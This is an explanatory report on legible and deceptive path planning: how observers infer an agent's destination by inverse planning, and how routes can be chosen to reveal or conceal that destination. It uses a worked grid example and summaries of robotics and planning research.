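# Planning routes that reveal or conceal intent from an observer

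## The agent, the route and the observer

People who watch a pedestrian, a delivery robot or a line of cars usually guess where it is going before it gets there. An agent that knows this can choose a route that makes the guess easier or harder. A warehouse robot may swing out early so that nearby workers can tell which shelf it is heading for, while a convoy may have reason to hide its destination. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a convoy that escorts a VIP to one of five possible destinations while an enemy waits to learn which, so as to send an assassin there. Roboticists call the planning of easily read routes legible motion planning, and researchers in automated planning call the planning of routes that conceal the destination deceptive path planning. Both depend on an estimate of what an observer will conclude from the part of the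 route already covered.

Routes of equal length can reveal different amounts about an agent's destination. In a small example made for this report, an agent moves on a grid, one cell left, right, up or down at each step. It starts at S, in column 4 of the bottom row, written (4,0). The two possible destinations are L at (0,6) and R at (8,6). Each is 10 steps from S, and they are 8 steps apart. The agent is going to L. The observer knows the map and both destinations, but not which one the agent has chosen.

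```
6   L u u u u . . . R
5   l . . . u . . . .
4   l . . . u . . . .
3   l . . . u . . . .
2   l . . . u . . . .
1   l . . . u . . . .
0   l l l l S . . . .
    0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
```

The "up first" route (marked u) climbs six cells and then goes left for four. The "left first" route (marked l) goes left for four cells and then climbs six. Both take 10 steps, and no route to L is shorter. On the up-first route, an observer learns nothing about whether the agent is heading for L or R until it turns at the top of column 4, because an agent bound for R could just as sensibly climb the same column. On the left-first route, the observer starts to learn the goal from the first step, which takes the agent away from R.

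### The route as a planning problem

Planning researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a general model of step-by-step choice. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) uses the standard parts of an MDP. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do there. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the immediate gain or loss from that move. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less, and terminal states end the process. "Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T, that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

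On the grid, the states are the cells and the actions are the four moves. Every move succeeds and has a cost of 1 (a reward of −1), and the process ends when the agent reaches its destination. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its steps. Without discounting, the route with the highest total reward is the one with the lowest cost, so the agent's problem is to find a shortest path. On a real street map, some steps would have a higher cost because of traffic or hills, and the lowest-cost route might not be the shortest in metres.

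A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action in each state. It is optimal for L if it reaches L at the lowest possible cost from any state. Many policies on this map are optimal for L. The agent could go up first, go left first, or choose between the two moves with equal probability in every cell where both shorten the way. The observer sees only the route the agent takes this time, not the policy that produced it.

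The two marked routes have the same path cost, so the choice between them depends on the observer. Lepers and colleagues build on the observer-aware MDP, which Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein introduced in 2021. In it, the agent's reward depends on the state, the action and the observer's current belief about the agent. A robot that benefits from being understood then does better on the left-first route, and a fugitive does better in column 4. This also makes planning more complex, because two agents in the same cell may have given the observer different impressions. The agent's position may therefore not be enough to plan from, and the planner has to track the observer's belief as well.

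### Goal, intention and preference

Researchers often use "intent" to mean whatever the observer is trying to find out. Lepers and colleagues use the neutral word "type", which can stand for an agent's goal, intentions or capabilities. These three need separating because the same behaviour may reveal one but not another.

A goal is the destination or outcome the agent is pursuing, in this case L. The goal set is the list of candidates the observer considers, here L and R. An intention is a goal together with the plan the agent has chosen for reaching it, so two agents with the same goal may have different intentions, one to climb first and the other to go left first. A preference is a ranking, either of outcomes (L over R) or of ways to reach them (taking fewer steps or staying far from walls). In an MDP, the reward function encodes preferences. An agent may walk to L but prefer R, because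 someone sent it there or because R is closed. An observer who sees it arrive therefore learns its goal but may learn very little about which outcome it prefers.

An observer who correctly identifies an agent's goal can still misread its route if they don't know why the agent prefers it. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) shows a robot taking a roundabout route to the expected goal because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall on the direct route. An observer who hasn't considered the arm thinks the robot is wasting steps.

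### What the observer believes

Before the agent moves, the observer gives each candidate goal a prior probability. With no reason to favour either destination on the grid, the observer gives each a prior of one half. Masters and Sardina also assume equal priors. After seeing part of the route, the observer revises the priors to posterior probabilities. The usual account of this revision is inverse planning, in which the observer considers how sensible the observed moves would be as a plan for each goal, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posteriors.

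The planner has no direct access to the observer's beliefs, so it uses an observer model, a rule that it assumes the observer follows. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes this as a second-order theory of mind. A theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs and aims to others. The observer uses a first-order one to think "the robot's goal is G". The robot needs a second level because it aims to make the observer think this. It therefore has to evaluate a route in the observer's version of the world. If that version differs enough from the planner's, a route that looks clear to the planner may not be clear to the observer.

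The versions can differ in the goal set. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes an office robot that can move down, left and right, but never up. The floor manager thinks it is fetching either coffee or mail. The robot is fetching coffee, and it can rule out the mail by moving below the point where it could still reach the mail. For a manager who is certain that these are the only options, this is as clear a signal as the robot can send. But a real manager may wonder whether the robot is going to empty the trash or has broken down. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add a hypothesis to the observer's list, that the agent is doing something the observer has not thought of. Strange behaviour then raises the probability of that hypothesis and can leave the true goal less believable than before. This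 correction seems fair. A planner that ignores it will tend to overestimate how well exaggerated movements reveal the goal.

What each side knows about the other also matters. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recall an older division of the observer's task. In "keyhole" recognition, the agent does not know that anyone is watching, or does not adjust to it. In "intended" recognition, the agent knows and signals its goal on purpose, and in "adversarial" recognition it knows and obstructs the observer. The observer may or may not suspect any of this, and much of the work on deceptive routes assumes a naive observer who does not. In the *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), for example, the adversary is passive (it watches and does not interfere) and assumes that agents follow optimal paths.

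### Legible, predictable and explicable

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, and predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legibility therefore depends on inferring the goal from the motion, and predictability on inferring the motion from the goal. For example, an observer who sees a person pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that the person wants coffee, while an observer who already knows this expects the beans to go into the grinder.

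Behaviour that an observer would expect can still leave the agent's goal unclear. Dragan and Srinivasa give the example of a robot hand that reaches for one of two objects on a table, a green one and a red one. If the hand goes straight for the green object, the motion is predictable, because anybody who knew the target would expect it. But it is not legible, because the beginning of the reach fits the red object too, so an observer who does not know the target cannot yet identify it. A hand that bends well away from the red object makes its target plain early on, but the bend makes the motion less predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People write neatly for a reader and by habit in a diary, and friends who opened the diary would not expect neat handwriting.

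Chakraborti and colleagues set out to organize these terms, which research groups had used in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. In their taxonomy, a legible plan leaves few goals that the agent might be pursuing. Their other two terms apply when the goal is known. An explicable plan is close to what the observer expects for that goal, and a predictable plan leaves few ways the agent might continue. Dragan and Srinivasa's "predictable" is broader because it includes matching the observer's expectation, which Chakraborti and colleagues call explicability.

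The grid shows why the finer distinction might be useful. Both marked routes are explicable to an observer who knows that the agent is bound for L, because both are as short as possible. Neither is predictable in the narrow sense at the start, when many equally short routes are still open. Once the up-first agent reaches the top of column 4, only one shortest route remains, and this observer can foresee every remaining step. An observer who does not know the goal still cannot tell at that point whether it is L or R. The robot with the protruding arm is the reverse case. Once it has started its detour, there may be only one way to finish, which makes the rest of the route predictable in the narrow sense, but an observer who expects the shortest route will find the whole route inexplicable.

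### Obfuscation, dissimulation and simulation

An agent can use the same reasoning to hide its intent from the observer. Chakraborti and colleagues treat goal obfuscation as the inverse of legibility, where the agent acts so that what the observer sees is consistent with as many goals as possible. Plan obfuscation is the inverse of predictability, and makes what the observer sees consistent with many plans. One does not guarantee the other. For example, an observer may know which border a smuggler is heading for but not which road the smuggler will take.

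A stricter requirement, called security, applies when the adversary has a copy of the planning program. The adversary could run the program once for each candidate goal and see which run matches the observed behaviour. A secure planner prevents this by producing the same observations whichever candidate goal is real. This is impossible if the observer can see the whole grid, because routes to L and R end in different places.

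Obfuscation need not actively mislead anyone. The distinction between concealing and misleading comes from the study of military deception and conjuring. In *Cheating* (1982), Bell and Whaley define deception as the advantageous distortion of perceived reality and divide it into two basic methods, hiding the real and showing the false. An example of hiding comes from 1944, when the Germans were bound to notice that General Patton's Third Army was moving towards Bastogne, so his deception planners sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which existed. A bird that flutters away from her nest as if crippled is showing the false. According to Bell and Whaley, all showing involves hiding, because a false display has to cover the truth, but hiding almost never involves showing.

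Masters and Sardina apply this pair to routes, calling hiding "dissimulation" and showing "simulation". The up-first route is dissimulation because R remains as plausible as L while the agent is in column 4. An agent that set off towards R and later doubled back to L would be simulating, and would take extra steps. Dissimulation may add no steps, since, as Masters and Sardina point out, a path can be both deceptive and optimal when it is a shortest path to more than one goal. The taxonomy of Chakraborti and colleagues swaps the two labels, using "simulation" for hiding and "dissimulation" for showing, but later papers keep Masters and Sardina's usage. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026), for example, matches its "ambiguous" strategy to dissimulation and its "decoy" strategy to simulation, and calls both illegible.

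"Deceptive" has a broader meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) notes that psychologists generally use the term, with disapproval, for fostering false beliefs in others. Masters and Sardina don't require a false belief. They count a step as deceptive if some other goal looks at least as probable as the real one, so a tie is enough. The deception can also end when the journey does. If the observer can see everything, the last step always ends at the true goal, so the agent can only delay the observer's recognition of it.

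Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* that an observer draws conclusions from legible and predictable behaviour in the same way whether or not they are true, so the methods for making a robot clear also work for making it misleading. They find that even explicable behaviour can mislead mildly. When a user is mistaken about how a robot works, a robot that acts as the user expects confirms the mistake, which they suggest could be called a white lie. Yammanuru and colleagues plan routes for a robot watched by both friendly and hostile observers, who each see a different part of the map, so it has to reveal its goal to the friendly ones and hide it from the hostile ones on the same trip.

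## How an observer infers a destination from part of a route

An observer who sees the agent step left from S can use inverse planning to work out how likely each destination is. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes inverse planning as a theory of how people understand each other's actions. In this basic version, the observer is naive and sees every step.

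### From costs to probabilities

The calculation starts by solving the planning problem for each goal, which gives the length of the shortest route to that goal from every cell. On the grid, this length is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal. From S, it is 10 to either destination. After one step left, it is 9 to L and 11 to R.

The observer then works out how much each available move would add to the shortest route. This is the length of the move, plus the shortest distance to the destination from the new cell, minus the shortest distance from the old one. If the agent is going to L, moving left or up from S adds nothing, because each move lies on a shortest route. Moving right adds 2, one for the step and one for undoing it.

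An observer who expected perfect planning would give the step right a probability of zero. Real agents make mistakes, so Baker and colleagues use a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, giving better options more but worse ones still some. Each move has a weight of e^(−k × added cost), where k is the rationality parameter, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of the weights. If k is 0, every move is equally likely whatever the goal. If k is very large, the agent almost always takes a move with the lowest added cost. With k = 1 and L as the goal, the weights at S are 1 for left, 1 for up and 0.135 for right, so the probabilities are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. If the goal is R, the values for left and right swap.

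Bayes' rule turns these probabilities of moves into probabilities of goals. A goal's posterior probability is proportional to its prior times the probability of the observed move given that goal. With equal priors, one step left gives L a posterior of 0.468 / (0.468 + 0.063), or 0.88.

For a longer route, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the successive moves, which means adding up their added costs. Most of the terms cancel, because the cheapest cost from each intermediate cell appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If we also leave out the sums that the softmax divides by, the result is a simple formula for the whole route:

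```
P(g | route) ∝ P(g) × exp( −k × [ cost so far
                                  + cheapest cost from here to g
                                  − cheapest cost from the start to g ] )
```

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for each goal and divides by the total. The bracket is the number of steps the agent will have wasted if it is going to g and takes the fewest possible steps from here. After one step left, this is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for L and 1 + 11 − 10 = 2 for R, which again gives L a posterior of 0.88. A second step left raises it to 0.98. On the up-first route, the bracket is 0 for both goals in every cell of column 4, so L stays at 0.5 for six steps and reaches 0.88 only when the agent turns left along the top row. An observer who trusts the agent's planning less learns less from the same move. With k = 0.5, for example, the first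 step left raises L only to 0.73.

### Why only the start and the current position matter

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, independently arrived at a similar observer model. They point out that Baker and colleagues' method needs a stored value for every action in every state, for every goal. For each goal, their own method needs only the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed moves and the lowest-cost plan that does not, both of which an ordinary planning program can find. If including the moves raises the cost of reaching a goal, that goal explains them badly. The odds of seeing the moves, given that goal, are exp(−k × cost difference).

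On the grid, the minimum cost of reaching L is 10 with or without the first step left, so the difference is 0 and the step has a probability of 0.5 given L. The minimum cost of reaching R is 12 with the step and 10 without it, so the step has a probability of 0.12 given R. The posterior of L is then 0.81, a little lower than the softmax result of 0.88, because this method compares taking the step with not taking it, while the softmax compares it with each of the other moves.

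In an example from the same paper, an agent wanders over an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals and follows no shortest path to any of them. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method, which accepted a goal only if some optimal plan matched the observations, would have ruled out all six. The 2010 method ranks them, and the true goal stands out after the eleventh step. Ramírez and Geffner also tested the 2010 method in six domains, including logistics and computer intrusion. With an optimal planner and 30% of the agent's actions visible, the true goal was among the most likely in at least 93% of the problems in every domain. The observed actions came from computer-generated plans, so the results are weak evidence about human agents.

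*Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) simplifies the method for agents moving around a map. It replaces the lowest-cost route that avoids the observed cells with the lowest-cost route overall, which produces the bracket in the formula above. The paper proves that the original and simplified cost differences are equal unless every lowest-cost route to the goal passes through the observed cells. It also shows that the observer can leave out the cost of the route so far.

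The reason is that the cost so far is the same number whichever goal the agent has. It multiplies every goal's score by the same factor, exp(−k × cost so far), and this factor disappears when the observer divides by the total. That leaves:

```
P(g | route) ∝ P(g) × exp( k × [ cheapest cost from the start to g
                                 − cheapest cost from here to g ] )
```

The bracket now measures progress, meaning how much closer the agent is to g than it was at the start. One step left moves the agent 1 closer to L and 1 farther from R, so the probability of L is again exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(−1)) = 0.88.

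The cancellation is exact in this exponential form. Masters and Sardina keep Ramírez and Geffner's probability formula, under which only the ranking of the goals stays the same. After one step left, their position-only version gives goal L a probability of 0.73, while the 2010 method gives it 0.81, though both rank L first. On maps of connected rooms, at most 37% of the position-only distributions matched the original ones exactly. This difference matters to planners who need to know how confident the observer is, rather than only which destination the observer considers likeliest.

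An observer who needs only the start and the current position can calculate the probabilities before any agent arrives. Masters and Sardina suggest drawing a "heat map" of an airport terminal, for example, so that security staff can concentrate on the places where the gate they want to protect becomes the most likely destination. On the grid, the heat map depends only on the column. The table gives the posterior of L in each column, with equal priors.

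| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| k = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Ignoring the path also discards evidence. Suppose the agent walks two cells left, returns to S and then climbs column 4. From its return onward, the formula gives each destination a probability of 0.5, as if the agent had never left. A person watching would probably suspect an errand or a change of mind. The four wasted steps also suggest that this agent does not always take short routes, so its next move is weaker evidence of its goal. But the detour has no effect on the formula's result, because it adds the same four steps whichever goal the agent has, and they cancel.

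The short formula also leaves out the other routes the agent could have taken. Suppose a third destination, M, is at the top of column 4. Each step up the column lies on a shortest route to all three destinations, so the formula gives each a probability of one third. But an agent going to M by a shortest route has to climb, while one going to L or R could have turned off at any cell. The full softmax accounts for this in the sums it divides by. With k = 1, it gives M a probability of 0.46 after one step up and 0.85 after five.

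Ramírez and Geffner use a similar example to defend their original cost difference, which also favours M. Masters and Sardina reply that the case is rare, since it never came up in their randomly generated problems, and that the original difference does not really count alternatives either. In their counterexample, one goal has 2 shortest routes and another has 3,003, yet both versions rate the goals as equally likely. This criticism of the 2010 method is fair, but it doesn't justify the short formula. The full softmax is the better observer model where one destination lies on the way to others.

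### How well the model predicts people's judgements

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on people who watched a dot move through simple mazes. In the first experiment, 16 participants saw the dot set off across a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals and a wall in the way. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw complete journeys and predicted how the same dot would travel from a new starting point.

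The researchers compared the ratings with four models. The simplest assumes one fixed goal, as the calculations on the grid do. A second lets the goal change on the way, and a third allows for a stop before the final goal. The last is a rule of thumb that uses only the latest move and predicts whichever goal lies in that direction. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

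| Model | Goal judged midway | Goal judged in hindsight | New route predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best inverse-planning model did very well in all three experiments, but which model was best varied, and the fixed-goal version always had the lowest correlation. A route planner that relies on the simple formula therefore uses a weaker model of people than the best results suggest. The rule of thumb came close to the best model in the first two experiments, because on most paths the latest move points to the same goal as the whole route.

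The differences came mainly from trials in which the wall had a gap. In some of these, the dot went around the wall although the gap offered a shorter way to goal B. Its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as if reasoning that a dot bound for B would have used the gap. Unlike the rule of thumb, the route formula accounts for this, because the shortest route from the start to B goes through the gap. But if the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B immediately, while the fixed-goal model still treated the detour as evidence against B.

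*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to agents who know only part of the map. In its example, a student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck to see what is parked behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although the scene contained no Mexican truck. To reach this conclusion, an observer has to infer both what the student believed and what he wanted.

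In 73 scenes of this kind, 16 participants rated the student's desires and beliefs. The full model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.72 and about zero for a version in which the student already knows where every truck is, and 0.75 and 0.10 for a version with no penalty for walking. A statistical model based on movement cues did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, 176 people used the agent's path to infer where hidden food carts stood. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, and the movement-cue model's at 0.61.

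These correlations are impressive, but they describe averages over participants, and the researchers fitted k to the ratings. The model also matched the ratings of desires by distinguishing seven broad types of scene. Within a type, its predictions were almost unrelated to the small differences in people's ratings.

An efficient route does not always reveal its destination quickly. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments by Berkovitz (2018) in which people often recognised the goals of far-from-optimal motions quickly and took longer to recognise those of optimal ones. This does not necessarily count against inverse planning, since the up-first route is also optimal and for six steps the formula gives no indication that the agent is going to L.

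### Where the model goes wrong

Inverse planning can require more comparisons than people can make. There are already 210 shortest routes from S to L, and a task with several stages can have far more. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) showed 47 participants part of the path of an agent collecting parts to build one of four products. The map held several copies of each part, so the agent could build any product in many ways. The correlation with participants' ratings was 0.765 for full inverse planning and 0.916 for a model in which observers favour plans that are easy to foresee from the moves so far.

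Full inverse planning fit worse when more parts remained to be collected. People seem to have considered what the agent could easily do next and overlooked more efficient plans it could have followed from the start. In the maze experiments, by contrast, people noticed when the dot passed by the one conspicuous gap. Nakahashi and Yamada designed their nine tasks to make the two models disagree, so 0.765 is not a typical score for inverse planning. Some participants also matched the full model better.

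Planning mistakes can also mislead a softmax observer, which treats every mistake as a slip in a single move by an agent that has otherwise thought the whole problem through. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models an observer who expects the agent to plan only a few steps ahead, act and then plan again. This observer also allows for slips and for moments when the agent confuses its goal with a similar one. In one of the paper's puzzles, an agent that wants a red gem uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and can then no longer reach the gem. The 18 participants in the analysis recognised at that moment that it wanted the red gem. The ordinary softmax observer became less confident in the red gem and shifted towards a yellow one that the agent could still reach. The route formula would do even worse,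 giving the red gem a posterior of zero because the lowest cost of reaching it is now infinite.

In a second puzzle, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word and produced "paer". People took this for a misspelling of "pear", but the softmax observer rated "reap" as more likely, which was fewer moves away. Across all trials, the model that allowed for mistakes correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the gem puzzle and 0.86 in the word puzzle. The softmax observer did slightly better than this model on simple slips in the gem puzzle. It also did well in the word puzzle when the agent could undo a short-sighted plan in one or two actions. It therefore seems good enough for small, reversible errors but unreliable for errors that take many actions to undo.

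The observer can also have the wrong k. The effect of k depends on the units of cost. If every cell on the grid were half as wide, each journey would take twice as many steps, and k = 1 would have the effect that k = 2 has now. The best-fitting values in the experiments of Baker and colleagues ranged from 0.5 to 5, depending on the task and the model. On the grid, this range would put the posterior of L after one step left anywhere from 0.73 to above 0.999. A single mistake by the agent would also mislead an observer with k = 5. If an agent bound for L stepped right once, the posterior of L would fall below 0.0001.

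The value of k affects how far ahead the leading destination is, but it can change which one leads only if the priors are unequal. If the observer starts 90% sure of R, one step left raises the probability of L to 0.45 with k = 1 and to 0.86 with k = 2. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, address this by estimating how far the agent is from optimal behaviour and adjusting the observer's confidence to match.

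None of this helps if the true goal is missing from the observer's list. Suppose the agent is really going to an unlisted goal at the bottom left corner, (0,0). After four steps left, the formula gives L a probability of 0.9997, and the observer has no reason to doubt this until the agent stops. Even a route that fits none of the listed goals may not alert the observer, because the probabilities add up to 1 however badly the goals fit. It can help to add the catch-all hypothesis of Sreedharan and colleagues, that the agent is doing something the observer has not thought of. This hypothesis need not become less likely as the agent wastes steps, which means the cost so far no longer cancels out of the formula.

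The observer could also treat every cell as a possible destination, as Baker and colleagues did for the model that best predicted new routes. If all 63 cells of the grid have equal priors and k = 1, the same four steps left give L a probability of only 0.12, equal to that of every other cell in column 0. This observer avoids false certainty but learns much less from the route. People usually manage with a short list of plausible destinations drawn from context. Alanqary and colleagues leave open how people come up with that list.

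## Choosing a route that reveals the destination

An agent that wants an observer to recognize its goal can predict what the observer would infer from each possible route to that goal, then take a route that makes the goal clear early. It needs a way to compare whole routes, since one may be clearer at the start and another in the middle.

### Scoring a route

Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa proposed a formal account of legible motion in 2013, and Dragan and Srinivasa build on it in their 2014 paper. Their legibility score takes the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, g*, at each moment t of the route, and averages these probabilities using a weight f(t):

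```
legibility = sum of [ f(t) × P(g* | route up to t) ] / sum of f(t)
```

The result lies between 0 and 1. One choice of weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration, which gives earlier moments more weight. The probabilities come from the same exponential formula that gave the posteriors on the grid.

With k = 1 and equal weights, the left-first route scores 0.99. The up-first route, whose first six steps reveal nothing, scores 0.69. If the weights fall from 10 for the first step to 1 for the last, the scores are 0.97 and 0.58. Both routes take 10 steps, so here the agent can be legible without taking a longer route. Of the 210 shortest routes to L, left-first has the highest score and up-first has the lowest.

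Dragan and Srinivasa measure predictability by exp(−cost), so the lowest-cost route is the most predictable. The two grid routes are equally predictable by this measure. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis explain in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) that the most predictable route is also the most legible if an efficient start towards the true goal would be a poor start towards every other goal. For example, if the only possible destinations are the two ends of a corridor, walking straight to one end is both predictable and legible.

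The score also depends on which other goals the observer considers. Suppose the alternative to L is N at (0,3), halfway up the left edge of the grid. The ranking reverses, because the left-first route now passes through N, while the up-first route climbs past N's row after three steps.

| Route to L | Alternative is R | Alternative is R, early steps count more | Alternative is N |
|---|---|---|---|
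| Left first | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Up first | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

A planner that has the wrong list of goals can therefore choose the less clear of two equally cheap routes.

### Exaggeration and its limits

A robot arm can reach an object by infinitely many paths, so a planner can't score them all. Dragan and Srinivasa start from the most efficient path, stored as a series of points. Their program calculates which small shift of the points would raise the legibility score fastest, makes that shift and repeats. If two objects stand side by side, the path gradually bulges away from the wrong one. Animators call this exaggeration and count it among their 12 principles. Here it results from raising the score, without anyone programming it explicitly.

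The bulge grows when the objects are closer together or nearer to the hand, because the direct path then gives the observer less evidence of the goal. For the middle one of three objects, the direct path is already the most legible, since a bulge to either side would suggest a neighbour. Likewise, if the true goal in the grid is M, at the top of column 4, and the alternatives are L and R, one step left from S lowers the probability of M from 0.33 to 0.11. To stay away from the other object, the legible path may pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, so a designer would want to check that it is safe.

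The bulge can also keep growing indefinitely. In Dragan and Srinivasa's main example, cost depends on the square of the speed, so the cost of reaching an object in a fixed time rises with the square of its distance. The farther the hand swings out, the larger the cost difference between the two objects, so a wider swing always raises the score a little more. This problem doesn't arise on the grid, where every step costs the same. Once the agent is in column 0, R is 8 steps farther than L, and going farther left would not widen the gap even if the map continued.

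A person who sees a robot's hand swing far out to the side may stop considering which of the two objects it is reaching for and wonder whether the robot has broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost and choose the most legible path within that limit. They call the permitted range a "trust region" because they trust their observer model only for paths that are not too strange.

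They tested the cap with an animated dot that moved towards one of two goals. Each participant saw the path for one of seven caps and stopped the video when they recognised the goal. In the 297 usable responses, legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. It did not fall significantly at high caps, although the researchers had expected it to. With the highest cap, 320, people tended to answer either almost immediately or near the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often right with a cap of 40 than with 320, and with 320 they believed more strongly that the dot was going to neither goal.

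These results support having a cap, but the best value applies only to one scene and one way of measuring cost, and how to set it elsewhere is still an open problem. A cap also doesn't fix the flaw in the observer model. The catch-all hypothesis of Sreedharan and colleagues addresses this flaw more directly by lowering the score of strange routes.

### From arm movements to plans and teams

An agent can also reveal its goal through the order of its actions. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, give the example of two partners assembling a cabinet. If one of them collects all the parts of the frame before starting to build, the other can see that the drawers are free to work on. If the first partner fetched each part only when it was needed, the other would learn this much later.

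*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* applies the idea to any task written in PDDL, a standard language for describing an agent's actions, when it can take them and what they change. An existing planning program first produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The method scores each plan by working out what the observer would believe after each action, averaging the results and subtracting a penalty for the plan's length. The agent follows the plan with the highest score. Like Masters and Sardina, the method models the observer by comparing the lowest-cost plan for each goal with the lowest-cost one that includes the observed actions, but it uses the ratio of the two costs instead of the difference.

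The paper reports tests in nine standard domains, with ten problems in each and four candidate goals per problem. With every action visible and no penalty for length, the chosen plans in a delivery domain were 3.1 times as legible as the shortest plans but 3.2 times as long. In a block-stacking domain they were 2.4 times as legible and 6.2 times as long, while in a computer-intrusion domain the method produced no improvement. With a small penalty, the plans in the delivery domain were only 17% longer than the shortest plans and still 1.4 times as legible. A penalty ten times larger removed nearly all the gains in legibility in every domain.

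Some of the long plans contained loops of actions that raised the score without advancing the task, perhaps partly because the score is averaged over steps. Suppose the left-first agent, once in column 0, takes one step up and one step back down before continuing to L. The observer is already almost certain of L, but two more steps scoring nearly 1 raise the average from 0.986 to 0.988. A penalty above about 0.0012 per step would outweigh this gain. All the tests used a simulated observer, so they show how much the score can improve but not how much better people would understand the agent's intent.

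Faria and colleagues tested whether legible behaviour helps a team finish sooner. In their simulations, a leader knows the order in which the team must visit the targets, and a follower has to infer each target from the leader's moves. An ordinary leader heads for the target efficiently, while a legible leader prefers moves that would be unlikely if it were heading for any other target.

In a foraging task, a leader and a follower had to meet at each of six food items. When the leader moved legibly, the follower recognised the next item up to about one step sooner on small grids and 8 to 17 steps sooner on grids of 10 by 10 or more. The team collected all the food significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two.

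The benefit was smaller when the targets could run away. On a 10-by-10 grid, two hunters chasing seven prey needed about 90 steps with a legible leader and 113 with an ordinary one. On the two larger grids, the leader's style made no significant difference to the number of steps. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader who takes time to signal gives the prey more opportunity to escape and form clusters. The followers were programs that used Bayesian inference, so the experiment is better evidence of how much legibility helps when followers can infer the leader's intent than of whether people could infer it.

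### Learning how expressive to be

The methods so far look for the most legible route, with a limit on how inefficient it can be. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user choose the level of legibility. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. The researchers generated many curved paths to one of two blocks, ranked them by legibility and trained the model to produce a path for any rank from −1 (most ambiguous) to +1 (most legible).

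In simulation, the paths changed smoothly across this scale. At +1 they were about as legible as those of Legibility Diffuser, an earlier system that always aims for high legibility. Shi and colleagues call the midpoint, 0, the most predictable setting. This label is questionable because a path in the middle of a legibility ranking need not be the most efficient one.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice between a legible path and an efficient one. The system draws an ellipse around the area between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot exaggerates its movement. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path. The researchers freeze an existing diffusion model and train two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the example paths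 and one on the most efficient fifth.

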